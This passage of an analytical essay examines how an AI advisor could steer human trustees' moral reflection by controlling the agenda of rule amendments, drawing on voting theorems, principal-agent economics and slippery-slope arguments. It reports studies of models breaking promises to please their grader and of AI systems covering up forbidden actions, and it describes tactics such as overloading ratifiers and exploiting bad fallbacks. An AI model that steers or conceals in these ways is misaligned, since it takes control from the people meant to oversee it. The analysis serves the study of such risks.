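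But people also change their minds about who they want to be. Ana might resolve to care more about later generations, but three months later have drifted back to caring more about the poor. The advisor could hold her to her original aim, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or adjust to her new one, which he calls chasing the horizon. To choose, it must decide whether her will has lapsed or she has genuinely changed her mind. An advisor that leaned slightly towards later generations could call the change a lapse, one that leaned towards the poor could call it growth, and Ana might accept either account.

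Lang proposes that the advisor reason with the user instead of deciding for her. It would point out mismatches between what Ana said, what she hopes to become and what she does, and it would not accept a radical change of course without an equally radical justification. He thinks this protects users from "value hijacking" by keeping them involved in the decision. This approach probably also helps against flattery, since the advisor is supposed to challenge people. It helps less against an advisor that understands more than the user, because someone still has to decide which mismatches are worth raising.

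### If no conclusion is correct

One objection is that if the trustees' values are under-defined, there is no correct path for an advisor to steer them away from. The bequest had to go somewhere, and the advisor's preference may seem no worse as a tiebreaker than the weather or the order in which the trustees read their books.

However, the definition of steering compares what the trustees would conclude under advisors with different preferences. That comparison makes sense even if there is no correct path and every possible conclusion is equally good. The objection challenges only whether anyone should mind steering.

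Gloor's own view gives people a reason to mind being steered. He thinks they can't simply wait for reflection to reveal their values, because at some point they have to commit to some. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that "you must actively create yourself". Gloor compares doing good to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can interpret differently without either being mistaken. Suppose a young athlete could happily have become either, but her coach wants marathon runners and designs her training so that she never discovers she is fast. The coach has made a choice that she would have expected to make herself, even though she hasn't ended up with the wrong kind of fitness.

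Lang makes a related point about what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where the options are on a par. The person settles such a choice by picking one option, which makes it worth choosing for her. More information doesn't settle it. If the advisor picks, even between two equally good options, it takes over the one part of the decision that only she could supply. A coin toss has less of this drawback because nobody else's wishes decide the outcome. People who agree to toss a coin would still object if they found that someone had weighted it.

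Gloor also sees nothing wrong with under-defined values if the person understands the situation and accepts it. They are a problem if she would change how she reflects after becoming aware of a hidden premise in her thinking. By this standard, something has gone wrong if the trustees would want to redo the vote after learning that the advisor had chosen the order of the questions for its effect. Asking whether they are happy with their conclusion doesn't help, since they might have been just as happy with a different one.

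The objection does narrow the complaint. Where conclusions are equally defensible, the only complaint left is that the wrong party chose the outcome, not that steering made it morally worse. Someone who finds the options arbitrary loses little by this, but Gloor argues that a person who already has firm convictions suffers a real loss if she gives them up. So the trustees might reasonably let the advisor break ties on questions that none of them cares about, provided they know it is doing so. But the objection doesn't apply if the advisor leads them past the defensible conclusions to one that hardly any sensible run would have reached.

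### If the advisor is wiser

The other main objection is that the advisor is steering, but the trustees should be glad of it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided they consider moral arguments carefully and sometimes change their values as a result.

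Like Gloor, Bentham's Bulldog starts from the moral catastrophes of the past, and adds that it would be suspicious if our society were the exception. Most people, for example, ignore the suffering of wild animals without having reasoned their way to that view. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim for virtue, while people evolved without any such aim. AIs could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to handle decisions that come too quickly for people to think through.

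Getting population ethics wrong could waste nearly all of the future's possible value, because plausible moral theories disagree sharply about what a good future looks like. Totalism evaluates a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that adding a happy life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that the best world according to a critical-level theory might have about 1% of the possible value by totalist standards, and that the best world according to totalism might be bad by the critical-level theory's standards.

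Bentham's Bulldog objects to letting people take advice from wise AIs while keeping the final say, arguing that Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a novice could veto his moves. People readily correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the advice that would make the most difference tends to be the advice they most want to refuse. Keeping humans in charge wouldn't preserve today's values either, since values change over long periods, and without guidance they will drift towards whatever spreads most easily.

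Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose trusting just any AI. Before people hand over most critical decisions, they should look for six things:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden scheming motives, either from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from research into their internal workings
- skill at philosophy, including a willingness to hold unpopular views and to revise them
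- no interest in locking in whatever they currently value
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question, with most decisions handed over only once the AIs are immensely superior to people
- a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and a period of consulting them on larger ones

The essay also suggests that governments could require the AIs of several leading companies to agree on a plan, and that an early handover should be reversible through some legal process.

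Some people who worry a great deal about AI sympathize with part of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls the choice between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human a close call, and would "probably pick Claude". Even so, evhub remains very worried about the alignment of future models.

The essay makes a good case for deferring to an AI that meets the conditions, at least for someone who thinks there are moral truths the AI could find, but it doesn't justify steering. If Ana, Ben and Chloe find the case convincing, they can pass an amendment that lets the advisor decide, knowing what they are giving up. An advisor that arranges the rules to produce its preferred conclusion takes the same power while the trustees believe they still hold it.

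The risk that the trustees might refuse its advice does not justify an advisor in steering them. A defender of benevolent steering could argue that, because of the selection effect, they will refuse exactly when the advice matters most, and this is where steering is most tempting. But the advisor would then be the sole judge of whether it was fit to overrule them, and the six conditions are meant to have other people judge this first. Steering would also interfere with their judgment, because people are supposed to be learning during the consultation period whether the AI gives good moral advice, and a group that it has led to its own opinions is likely to be impressed by how often it is right.

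The chess comparison also leaves out that people know Carlsen is better than a novice because he wins, and population ethics has no comparable test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs surpass the best humans at philosophy, and building benchmarks. Philosophers could probably recognise an AI that argues better than they do, but they disagree about the questions on which most of the value supposedly depends, so they couldn't confirm its answers to those. Besides, the trustees' veto only keeps the current rules in force for the time being. Refusing a good amendment can do harm if a decision is urgent, but reflection on how to spend a bequest can usually wait.

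*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* falls between these positions. It accepts that an AI aligned with "the good" might be easier to build than one aligned with humans, but warns that the attempt might not fail gracefully. It argues that first making many people wiser and better at coordinating would be safer. They might later choose to hand over control, but they would already be reflecting well by then, so a good outcome wouldn't depend on the handover happening to produce good reflection.

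### Repeating the reflection with different advisors

The definition suggests that we can test for steering by repeating the reflection with advisors of different leanings and checking whether the conclusion changes. One group of trustees might work with an advisor that favours animals, and a similar group with one that favours later generations. The groups have to be separate because people who have finished reflecting can't start again as they were. Gloor's retreat avoids this problem by using simulated copies of the visitor, and these copies would all start from the same state.

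Comparing one pair of groups would show very little, since two groups with the same advisor might also disagree. Suppose ten groups use each advisor, with seven of the first ten choosing animals and three of the second ten. If every group had a 50% chance of choosing animals whichever advisor it used, a gap at least that large would still appear about 12% of the time. With forty groups per advisor and the same percentages, it would appear less than 0.1% of the time.

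The test's main weakness is that it can't detect a bias that all the advisors share. Suppose the true figures are 70% for animals with the first advisor and 30% with the second, and that both then acquire a habit of asking for short documents, which adds 20 points for animals. The figures become 90% and 50%, but the gap is still 40 points, so the test result doesn't change. If neither advisor had any leaning of its own, the habit would raise both figures from 50% to 70%, and the test would show nothing wrong because the figures would still match.

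This is a realistic worry, because companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods. It also weakens Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to require several companies' AIs to agree. Agreement would protect well against one company's private agenda, but much less against an error that all the companies had built in. Researchers could widen the range by training advisors with unusual leanings, but they can only vary the biases they have thought of.

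Capable advisors might also recognise the test and behave impartially until it was over. Alongside it, the trustees could run a less demanding version, in which advisors of different leanings draft amendments for the same group and the trustees compare whose cause each draft would help. This version has the same weakness. The trustees could also replay old questions under the old and new rules, which varies the rules instead of the advisor.

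### Aims that nobody chose

Premise 2 is that the advisor prefers some conclusion and acts on it. There is now good evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers didn't intend, though the aim studied isn't a moral one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. This is usually hard to observe because the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model trying to please the grader behaves the same way as one trying to do what the developers want.

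The researchers' solution has the same structure as the definition of steering. They take two copies of a model and train them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then have to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can complete a coding task by breaking that promise.

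They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that involved no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. What the grader rewarded also had more influence on the late version in tests of harmless coding style choices, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

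Højmark and colleagues note that their results come from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short programming tasks. Their method also measures only the relative influence of the authorities they thought to include, so something else could have a stronger influence than any of them. This is another form of the shared bias problem.

Written reasoning may become less useful for spotting such aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also says that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

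Developers have some influence over the goals models learn. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, carried over to unfamiliar situations.

None of this shows that a model favors one answer in population ethics or would amend rules to obtain it. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval would lean towards a moral conclusion, such as one about farm animals, only if it predicted that graders would score that conclusion well. If different companies' graders rewarded similar conclusions, their advisors would lean the same way. The promise-breaking experiment also involved a single obvious choice, whereas steering by amendment requires a model to predict how a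 rule will affect people's later decisions.

Researchers could adapt the method to test this more directly. They could teach one copy of an advisor that its grader favours spending on animals while its developers favour later generations, teach a second copy the reverse, and ask both to draft amendments for the same trustees. If each copy's amendments helped the cause its grader favoured, the result would show that a model can turn a preference about a moral conclusion into changes of procedure. It would not show which preferences ordinary training produces, because the researchers would have planted this one.

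## How a series of approved changes can end where nobody wanted

An advisor that wants a particular conclusion still needs the trustees' approval for every change to the rules. The cuts to their study hours showed that a series of approved amendments can leave all of them worse off. But to steer them, the advisor must be able to choose where the series ends. Political scientists and economists have studied this power since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures where one person decides what the others vote on.

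### Three trustees and four rule sets

Suppose the trustees can divide their thirty hours of study in only four ways, called z, y, x and w. They start with z, the baseline.

| Hours of study | Poverty today | Farm animals | Later generations | Advisor's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z (baseline) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| y | 7 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| x | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| w | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each want as many hours as possible for their own cause, and the advisor wants as many as possible for its briefing. The hours are illustrative, but they produce the same rankings as an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023).

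| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Chloe | y | z | w | x |
| Advisor | w | x | y | z |

If the trustees consider only the current vote, the advisor can propose y, then x, then w. Ben and Chloe approve y, Ana and Ben approve x, and Ana and Chloe approve w. Each proposal passes 2 to 1, yet all three trustees prefer z, where they started, to w, where they finish. This is possible because the majority's preferences form a cycle: y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when voters have many issues to trade off, whoever sets the agenda can use such cycles to lead short-sighted voters to any result.

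Trustees who look ahead are harder to steer, at least if the advisor must announce all its proposals beforehand. Its best plan is then to announce a vote on x followed by a vote on y. If the trustees refuse x, Ben and Chloe will replace z with y in the next vote. Ana and Ben both prefer x to y, so they approve x and then refuse y, which gives the advisor its second choice.

It can't get w this way, whatever agenda it announces. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that voters with foresight who follow a fixed agenda never end up at an option that the starting point "covers". Here the starting point, z, covers w because a majority prefers z to w, and the only rule set that beats z, which is y, also beats w.

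Ali and colleagues study a proposer that doesn't announce anything. It makes each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, and it can't commit to later proposals. If there are three votes, an advisor in this position still gets w, even though it can no longer make threats that it wouldn't want to carry out and the trustees foresee everything it will do.

We can see why by starting with the last vote. No vote follows it, so each trustee just compares the proposal with the current rules, and the advisor proposes the rule set it likes best among those that would pass. If z is in force, only y would pass. If y is in force, only x would pass. If x is in force, w would pass.

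Suppose two votes are left and z is in force. If the trustees refuse y, the advisor will propose it again at the last vote and it will pass. If they approve y, x will pass at the last vote. Ana and Ben prefer x to y, so they approve y, and the result is x. If y is in force instead, refusing x leads to x and approving it leads to w. Ana and Chloe prefer w to x, so they approve x, and the result is w.

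If z is in force with three votes left, approving y therefore leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Ana and Chloe prefer w to x, so y passes. The table shows the final result for each starting point.

| Rules in force | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

Ana first votes to replace z, her favourite, with y, which she likes least. She does this because z would be replaced in a later vote anyway, and her real choice is between ending up with w, her second-best, or x, her third. The same is true at every vote, so Ana and Chloe approve all three changes and Ben opposes all three.

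The advisor could skip the small steps here and propose w at the first vote. Ana and Chloe would approve it for the same reason, although everyone in the room prefers the rules they already have.

As with the cuts to study hours, the trustees would do better to refuse every proposal, but they can't rely on each other to do so. If z were still in force at the last vote, Ben and Chloe could each gain an hour by approving y.

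### When the proposer can get its favourite

Ali and colleagues call a situation manipulable if, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that when the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the proposer gets its favourite from every starting point, given enough votes, if and only if the situation is manipulable. One vote fewer than the number of options is always enough, so three are enough for the trustees' four rule sets.

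The proof generalises the reasoning above. Each extra vote moves the final result to the option the proposer likes best among those that would beat the previous result. Every move is an improvement for the proposer, so the result can never return to an earlier option. Because there are finitely many options, the result must eventually stop changing, and in a manipulable situation it can only stop at the proposer's favourite.

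One person's ranking can break the chain. Suppose Chloe preferred x to w. She and Ben would then refuse to exchange x for w, and the advisor could not get its first choice however many votes it held. It would still get x, which Ana and Chloe like less than the baseline, so the theorem's failure would limit the damage but not prevent it.

When people can choose among only a few options, some combinations of rankings are manipulable and others aren't. The results are more worrying for rules that can vary by degrees. Ali and colleagues analyse a standard model in which everyone has an ideal policy and judges other policies by their distance from it. If policies differ on only one dimension, such as total study time, the advisor can't move the trustees once the rules match the middle trustee's ideal. With two dimensions, the advisor can still be stuck, for instance if its own ideal is far from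 everyone else's. With three or more, the situation is almost always manipulable.

This holds even if the voters want nearly the same thing and the proposer wants something very different. Exact agreement among the voters would prevent it, but slight differences are enough in principle, although the proposer might then need to hold a great many votes. This also means an advisor gains by combining issues. If the trustees are arguing about study hours, the advisor would benefit from adding the order of voting and the stopping time to the same package, even if it already liked the current rules on both.

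Reflection procedures have many rules that could serve as dimensions, so the condition is plausible. It is much less clear whether people rank such rules roughly by how close they are to an ideal.

The proposer can also manipulate decisions about how to divide something, and needs few votes to do it. Suppose the trustees can divide their thirty hours down to the minute, and each still cares only about their own cause.

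| Minutes of study | Poverty today | Farm animals | Later generations | Advisor's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| After the first amendment (Ben and Chloe approve) | 0 | 601 | 601 | 598 |
| After the second (Ana and Chloe approve) | 1 | 0 | 602 | 1,197 |
| After the third (Ana and Ben approve) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1,797 |

Each time, the advisor takes nearly everything from one trustee and gives the other two a minute each. After three votes it has all but three minutes. Ali and colleagues prove that three votes are enough for any problem of this kind under simple majority rule, and that foresight doesn't help the voters. If the trustees refused the first amendment, the two remaining votes would leave Ana with one minute and Ben with none. If they approve it, Ana ends up with two minutes and Ben with one, so both have a reason to go along with the whole plan.

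### From legislatures to rules of reflection

No real group would hand over its study time for the sake of a minute each, and it is worth asking why the theorem says that it would. Ali and colleagues wrote about legislatures, and applying their results to a reflection procedure is an inference. How well it carries over depends on the model's assumptions:

- **Only one party can make proposals.** This is the trustees' arrangement, and probably the assumption that does the most to give the advisor its power.
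- **The proposer knows how every voter ranks the options.** People who are still working out their values may not have a settled ranking for even a well-informed advisor to learn.
- **Everyone knows which vote will be the last.** This would be true if the trustees had to pay out the bequest by a certain date (with no end in sight, the advisor could get only y in the example with four rule sets).
- **Only the final rules matter to the voters.** Trustees who amend their rules while they reflect have to live with each version for a while. Ana would be less willing to pass through y if it meant spending several months under the rules she likes least.
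- **Voters can't make binding agreements.** Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken the proposer. Three people who trust each other might well keep a promise that a large legislature couldn't.

The worked examples also assume that each trustee wants only more time for one cause. People who set up a procedure for moral reflection will usually also care about the quality of the procedure. Suppose Ana and Ben would refuse any rules that gave some cause less than five hours, whatever they got in return. Their two votes out of three would then protect five hours for each cause, fifteen in all, and the advisor's briefing could take at most the other fifteen. With limits like this, the advisor still has power, but only to bring about rules that a majority can tolerate.

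There is some evidence that real proposers have considerable influence. Ali and colleagues cite findings that US congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups donate more to legislators who control procedure. These findings don't show that anyone has near-dictatorial power, and committee chairs differ from ordinary members in other ways that may help explain their influence.

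The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine tested this more directly in a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on how many aircraft to own and of which types. They worked out an agenda that would lead the other members to choose the fleet the two of them preferred, and the club chose it. They published their account in 1977.

One meeting can't show how often this works, and nobody knows which aircraft the club would have chosen with a different agenda. Laboratory experiments can address the second problem by holding people's preferences fixed and changing only the agenda. Plott and Levine (1978) ran follow-up experiments of this kind and reported them in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they had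 not found the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the effect.

The flying club resembles the trustees more than a legislature does, because its members presumably saw the agenda as a convenience rather than a way to get a particular result. But Plott and Levine arranged the questions for a single decision and didn't have to get the club to approve a series of changes to its own rules.

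### One person with consistent preferences

All these results depend on disagreement, because the proposer needs a different majority, or at least a divided group. Suppose instead that Ana is reflecting alone, and approves a series of amendments because she prefers each new set of rules to the one before. If her preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever she prefers A to B and B to C she also prefers A to C, then she must prefer the last set of rules to the baseline, however long the series is.

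This argument works only if her preferences stay the same throughout and she understands what each set of rules will do. If both are true, premise 3 is false for a single person.

The advisor could still steer Ana. Suppose she would prefer any of five sets of rules to her current ones, and each set leads to a different conclusion. The advisor can steer her toward one of these conclusions by proposing only the set that leads to it. Ana ends up with better rules by her own standards, but the advisor has chosen which ones. Consistency protects her from ending up worse off, but to guard against this kind of steering she would need a second source of proposals or her own search for alternatives.

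One person can approve every change in a series and still end up with a bad result through ignorance, because the steps are too small for her to notice, or because her standards change along the way.

### Steps too small to notice

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described the problem of small steps in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers the higher one with the extra money. By setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that, as White (2017) puts it, he would return the whole $10 million to turn the device off.

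The self-torturer's preferences aren't transitive. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he doesn't prefer 1,000 to 0. In the version told in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he also knows what lies ahead, because he can try out the settings before he starts and learns on the first day that the highest is intolerable. Futility Closet also quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another".

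An advisor could use the same structure with Ana. Her rules require her to spend ten hours studying the strongest objections to her view. The advisor proposes cutting one minute to save her some trivial inconvenience. She can't believe that the six-hundredth minute affects her judgment, and she is probably right that she would never notice the difference. But she could say the same about every other minute, and after 600 such amendments she would not be studying the objections at all.

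The self-torturer does seem to be making a mistake, though. If he would pay $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, then they harmed him by an average of at least $10,000 each, which is as much as he was paid for each. So if the harm of the whole is the sum of the harms of the steps, at least some steps were not worth taking, even though he couldn't feel any of them. His mistake is to treat a difference he can't feel as no difference. Someone could deny that the harms add up this way, which would make the puzzle harder to dismiss. But it is natural to think that ten hours of study are worth something because the minutes are, so Ana can value a minute at its share of the whole instead of asking whether she would miss it.

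Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to take one more step when he gets there. He would also need to choose the point himself, because an advisor that recommended one would have another chance to influence the result.

### Standards that change with each step

The self-torturer regrets where he ends up. A more troubling case is someone who ends up satisfied because each change has altered the standards by which she judges the next one. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with Gandhi, who is offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, but a Gandhi with 99% of his pacifism is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity. He accepts, and then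 gets the same offer again.

On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But a Gandhi with 95% of the original pacifism decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares a little less. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with someone 5% more murderous than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets.

Alexander says real cases will resemble this one if, each time we change the rules, we also change our opinion about how the rules should change. Reflection procedures are especially prone to this, because their rules determine what shapes a person's opinions. Suppose Ana thinks she should spend ten hours on objections to her view, but would settle for nine. She changes the rule to nine, and after several months of hearing fewer objections she is more confident, thinks nine is about right, and would settle for eight.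 After ten such amendments, she spends no time on objections. Unlike the self-torturer, she may have no wish to go back, because she now thinks the objections were a waste of time.

The stability condition fails here, so the argument that a consistent person is protected doesn't apply. The advisor can lead her somewhere she didn't want to go even if nothing is wrong with her preferences at any one time. It only has to know how each amendment will affect her and wait long enough for her to get used to it before proposing the next.

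Alexander's remedy is a fixed limit, which he calls a "Schelling fence" after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that gains special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills. If he doesn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend matters because the 95% Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90%, and will be just as sincere about stopping there. Ana could similarly decide now never to spend less than eight hours on objections, and ask Ben to hold her to it.

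A fixed limit lets people accept some small, worthwhile changes. Refusing even the first pill would prevent the slide, but Alexander finds it odd to turn down a million dollars to avoid a barely detectable difference. However, the limit is arbitrary, so an advisor can always argue, often correctly, that a slightly different one would work as well.

The Gandhi example is persuasive because we know that he should not become a murderer, but moral reflection can also change values that ought to change. Someone brought up to approve of slavery might lose confidence in it a little at a time, with each doubt making the next easier to accept. Judged by his original values, this looks exactly like taking the murder pills. If he had promised to keep 95% of his opinions, he would have protected his worst ones. So it seems better to limit changes to the rules of reflection than changes to its conclusions.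 A required minimum time for objections would have helped him stop approving of slavery without forcing him to keep any particular belief.

### Whether people overlook gradual change

These examples show what could happen, but not whether people really do approve a change more readily when it comes in small steps. A well-known set of experiments seemed to settle that question. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so they gained from approving high ones. They also had to sign a statement that they believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth, and risked a $5 penalty if a random check showed it wasn't.

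The jar always held about $10. In the first experiment, half of the 76 participants saw estimates that were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the final six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the other group approved 24%. In a second experiment, the approval rates were 43% and 12%. When participants in the second experiment then made their own estimates, the gradual group's averaged $11.14 and the other group's averaged $10.23, so the slow rise may have changed how much they thought the jar held.

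This evidence hasn't held up, though it would have been the most relevant available, because an approver who lets inflated estimates through is quite like a ratifier. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

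Other researchers have studied people's own misconduct, with mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people could cheat on a task for money. When the opportunities to cheat started small and grew, people cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions.

Bribery seems to work the other way round. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes a study in which 86 students played the head of a construction company who wanted a contract. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet and later offer him a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. The odds of offering the holiday were 4.82 times as high in the second group. For example, if half of the second group had offered it, about 17% of the first group would have.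 PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) says the researchers found the same pattern across four studies.

A person who takes a bribe has to overcome his own scruples, perhaps several times if he does it in stages, whereas a trustee ratifying an amendment only has to let it pass. So the bribery studies don't show that trustees would be alert to gradual amendments. But after the failed replication, there is no good experimental evidence here that they would be less alert to gradual amendments than to sudden ones. The case for premise 3 has to rest on the theorems and the reasoning about individual preferences, neither of which assumes that anyone fails to notice what is happening.

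### Whether this is a slippery slope fallacy

Someone might object that this is just a slippery slope argument. People often oppose a sensible measure by predicting that it will lead to a terrible one, without explaining why anybody would take the later steps. The trustees can approve the first two amendments and refuse the third if they dislike it.

The objection is right about many such predictions. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years while still tolerating other unpopular opinions. The objection also holds completely for a single person with stable, transitive and informed preferences, because she can stop whenever the next step is worse.

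Alexander proposes that a slippery slope is real only if a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies, as well as affecting the world directly. Gandhi's pills reduce his willingness. To illustrate a loss of ability, Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1% each. If most religions don't mind bans on the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains, those three groups drop out of politics. The atheists then have 49 votes against 48 and can ban every other religion. An amendment that removed a trustee's vote, or let the advisor decide when a vote takes place, would also reduce the trustees' ability to oppose later amendments.

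The trustees' four rule sets show that this test is too narrow. None of the three amendments changes what Ana, Ben and Chloe want or takes away anyone's vote. They approve the later steps because the advisor chooses what each vote is about, so rejecting a proposal doesn't mean keeping the current rules. To answer the charge of fallacy, one has to show who would approve each step and why, and the trustees' rankings show this for every vote.

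The same standard applies to anyone who wants to block an amendment. If Ben objects that a change in study hours could start a series, he should be able to say what the next proposal might be and which two trustees would back it. If he can't, the danger of a slippery slope gives him no reason to refuse an amendment that is good in itself.

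## Why approval protects little when the proposer knows more

To say what the next proposal might be, Ben has to work out what each rule would do, and the advisor can do this better. Ali and colleagues' theorem on agenda power assumes that every voter has perfect foresight, and even then a divided group can lose. Premise 4 drops that assumption, so the advisor doesn't need the trustees to disagree, because all three may approve a rule whose effects they have misjudged.

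### The right to decide and control over decisions

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives in turn often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

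In their model, an executive has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate advises her. The projects look alike at first and some would do serious damage, so she won't pick one blindly. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

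Suppose a manager's favourite project is worth 100 to her, and her subordinate's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. She has a 10% chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and he has a 90% chance. She then makes an informed choice 10% of the time, and approves his choice the 81% of the time when only he is informed (0.9 × 0.9). Ignoring the effort of investigating, she can expect to gain 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 60 = 58.6. If she refused every project she hadn't investigated herself, she could expect only 10. It is therefore sensible for her to approve projects she doesn't understand, even though this gives her subordinate control of most decisions.

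The trustees have formal authority over their rules, and the advisor has real authority whenever they approve an amendment whose effects they can't work out. But the executive's policy of approving everything the subordinate recommends makes sense only because the model assumes that his favourite is usually good for her too. If his favourite cost her 20 on average, the policy would give her an expected loss of 6.2, and she should refuse. An executive can look at past profits to see which case she is in. The trustees have no comparable figure, because there is no agreed measure of how well a group has reflected.

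Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate. One is overload, because someone responsible for too many decisions has little time to study any of them. An advisor that can draft fifty amendments in an afternoon will overload three people, even unintentionally.

Dividing supervision can have the same effect. Suppose checking an amendment properly takes one trustee two hours and saves each of the three trustees an hour on average. The group gains an hour overall, but whoever does the checking loses one, so each would rather leave it to the others. They could solve this by taking turns, but joining late would be harder to make up for. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. Trustees who first hear of an amendment when it is ready for a vote are in much the same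 position.

### Why bad rules help the proposer

A ratifier may have to accept a proposal she doesn't much like, even if she understands it perfectly. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models public budgets that an official proposes and voters can only accept or reject. Everyone in the model has full information, but the official can still get a larger budget than the typical voter wants.

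Suppose Ana is reflecting alone and thinks the advisor should brief her for ten hours a month. Her current rules allow seven, three below her ideal (−3). She minds an hour too many and an hour too few equally, so she will accept any increase up to thirteen hours (+3). An advisor that wants as much briefing time as possible will propose thirteen, or slightly less to make sure she prefers it to seven. Ana would prefer ten, but she can't hold out for it because only the advisor can propose it.

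| Current rules | Most that Ana will accept | Hours the advisor gains |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (five hours) | +5 (fifteen hours) | 10 |
| −3 (seven hours) | +3 (thirteen hours) | 6 |
| −1 (nine hours) | +1 (eleven hours) | 2 |
| 0 (ten hours) | 0 (ten hours) | 0 |

The worse the current rules are, the more the advisor can extract for improving them. If the briefings would lapse unless Ana renewed them, she would accept up to twenty hours. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them. They admit this looks perverse, but an official who has to ask for everything can threaten voters with no public services at all. He needn't be cynical to do this; their example is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that schools need more money.

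A later change to Oregon's school budget rules provides a test. School districts had to ask voters to approve any budget above a fixed limit, which depended partly on what the district had spent in 1916. If voters refused, the district fell back to that limit, which was often very low or even zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least as many dollars after a no vote as they had spent the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to use a bad fallback to win approval for relatively large budgets. The reasoning carries over well to an AI advisor, because it depends only on one party making the proposals and on what happens after a refusal. It suggests that the trustees should put a lot of work into their baseline, and avoid rules that lapse if they don't approve a replacement.

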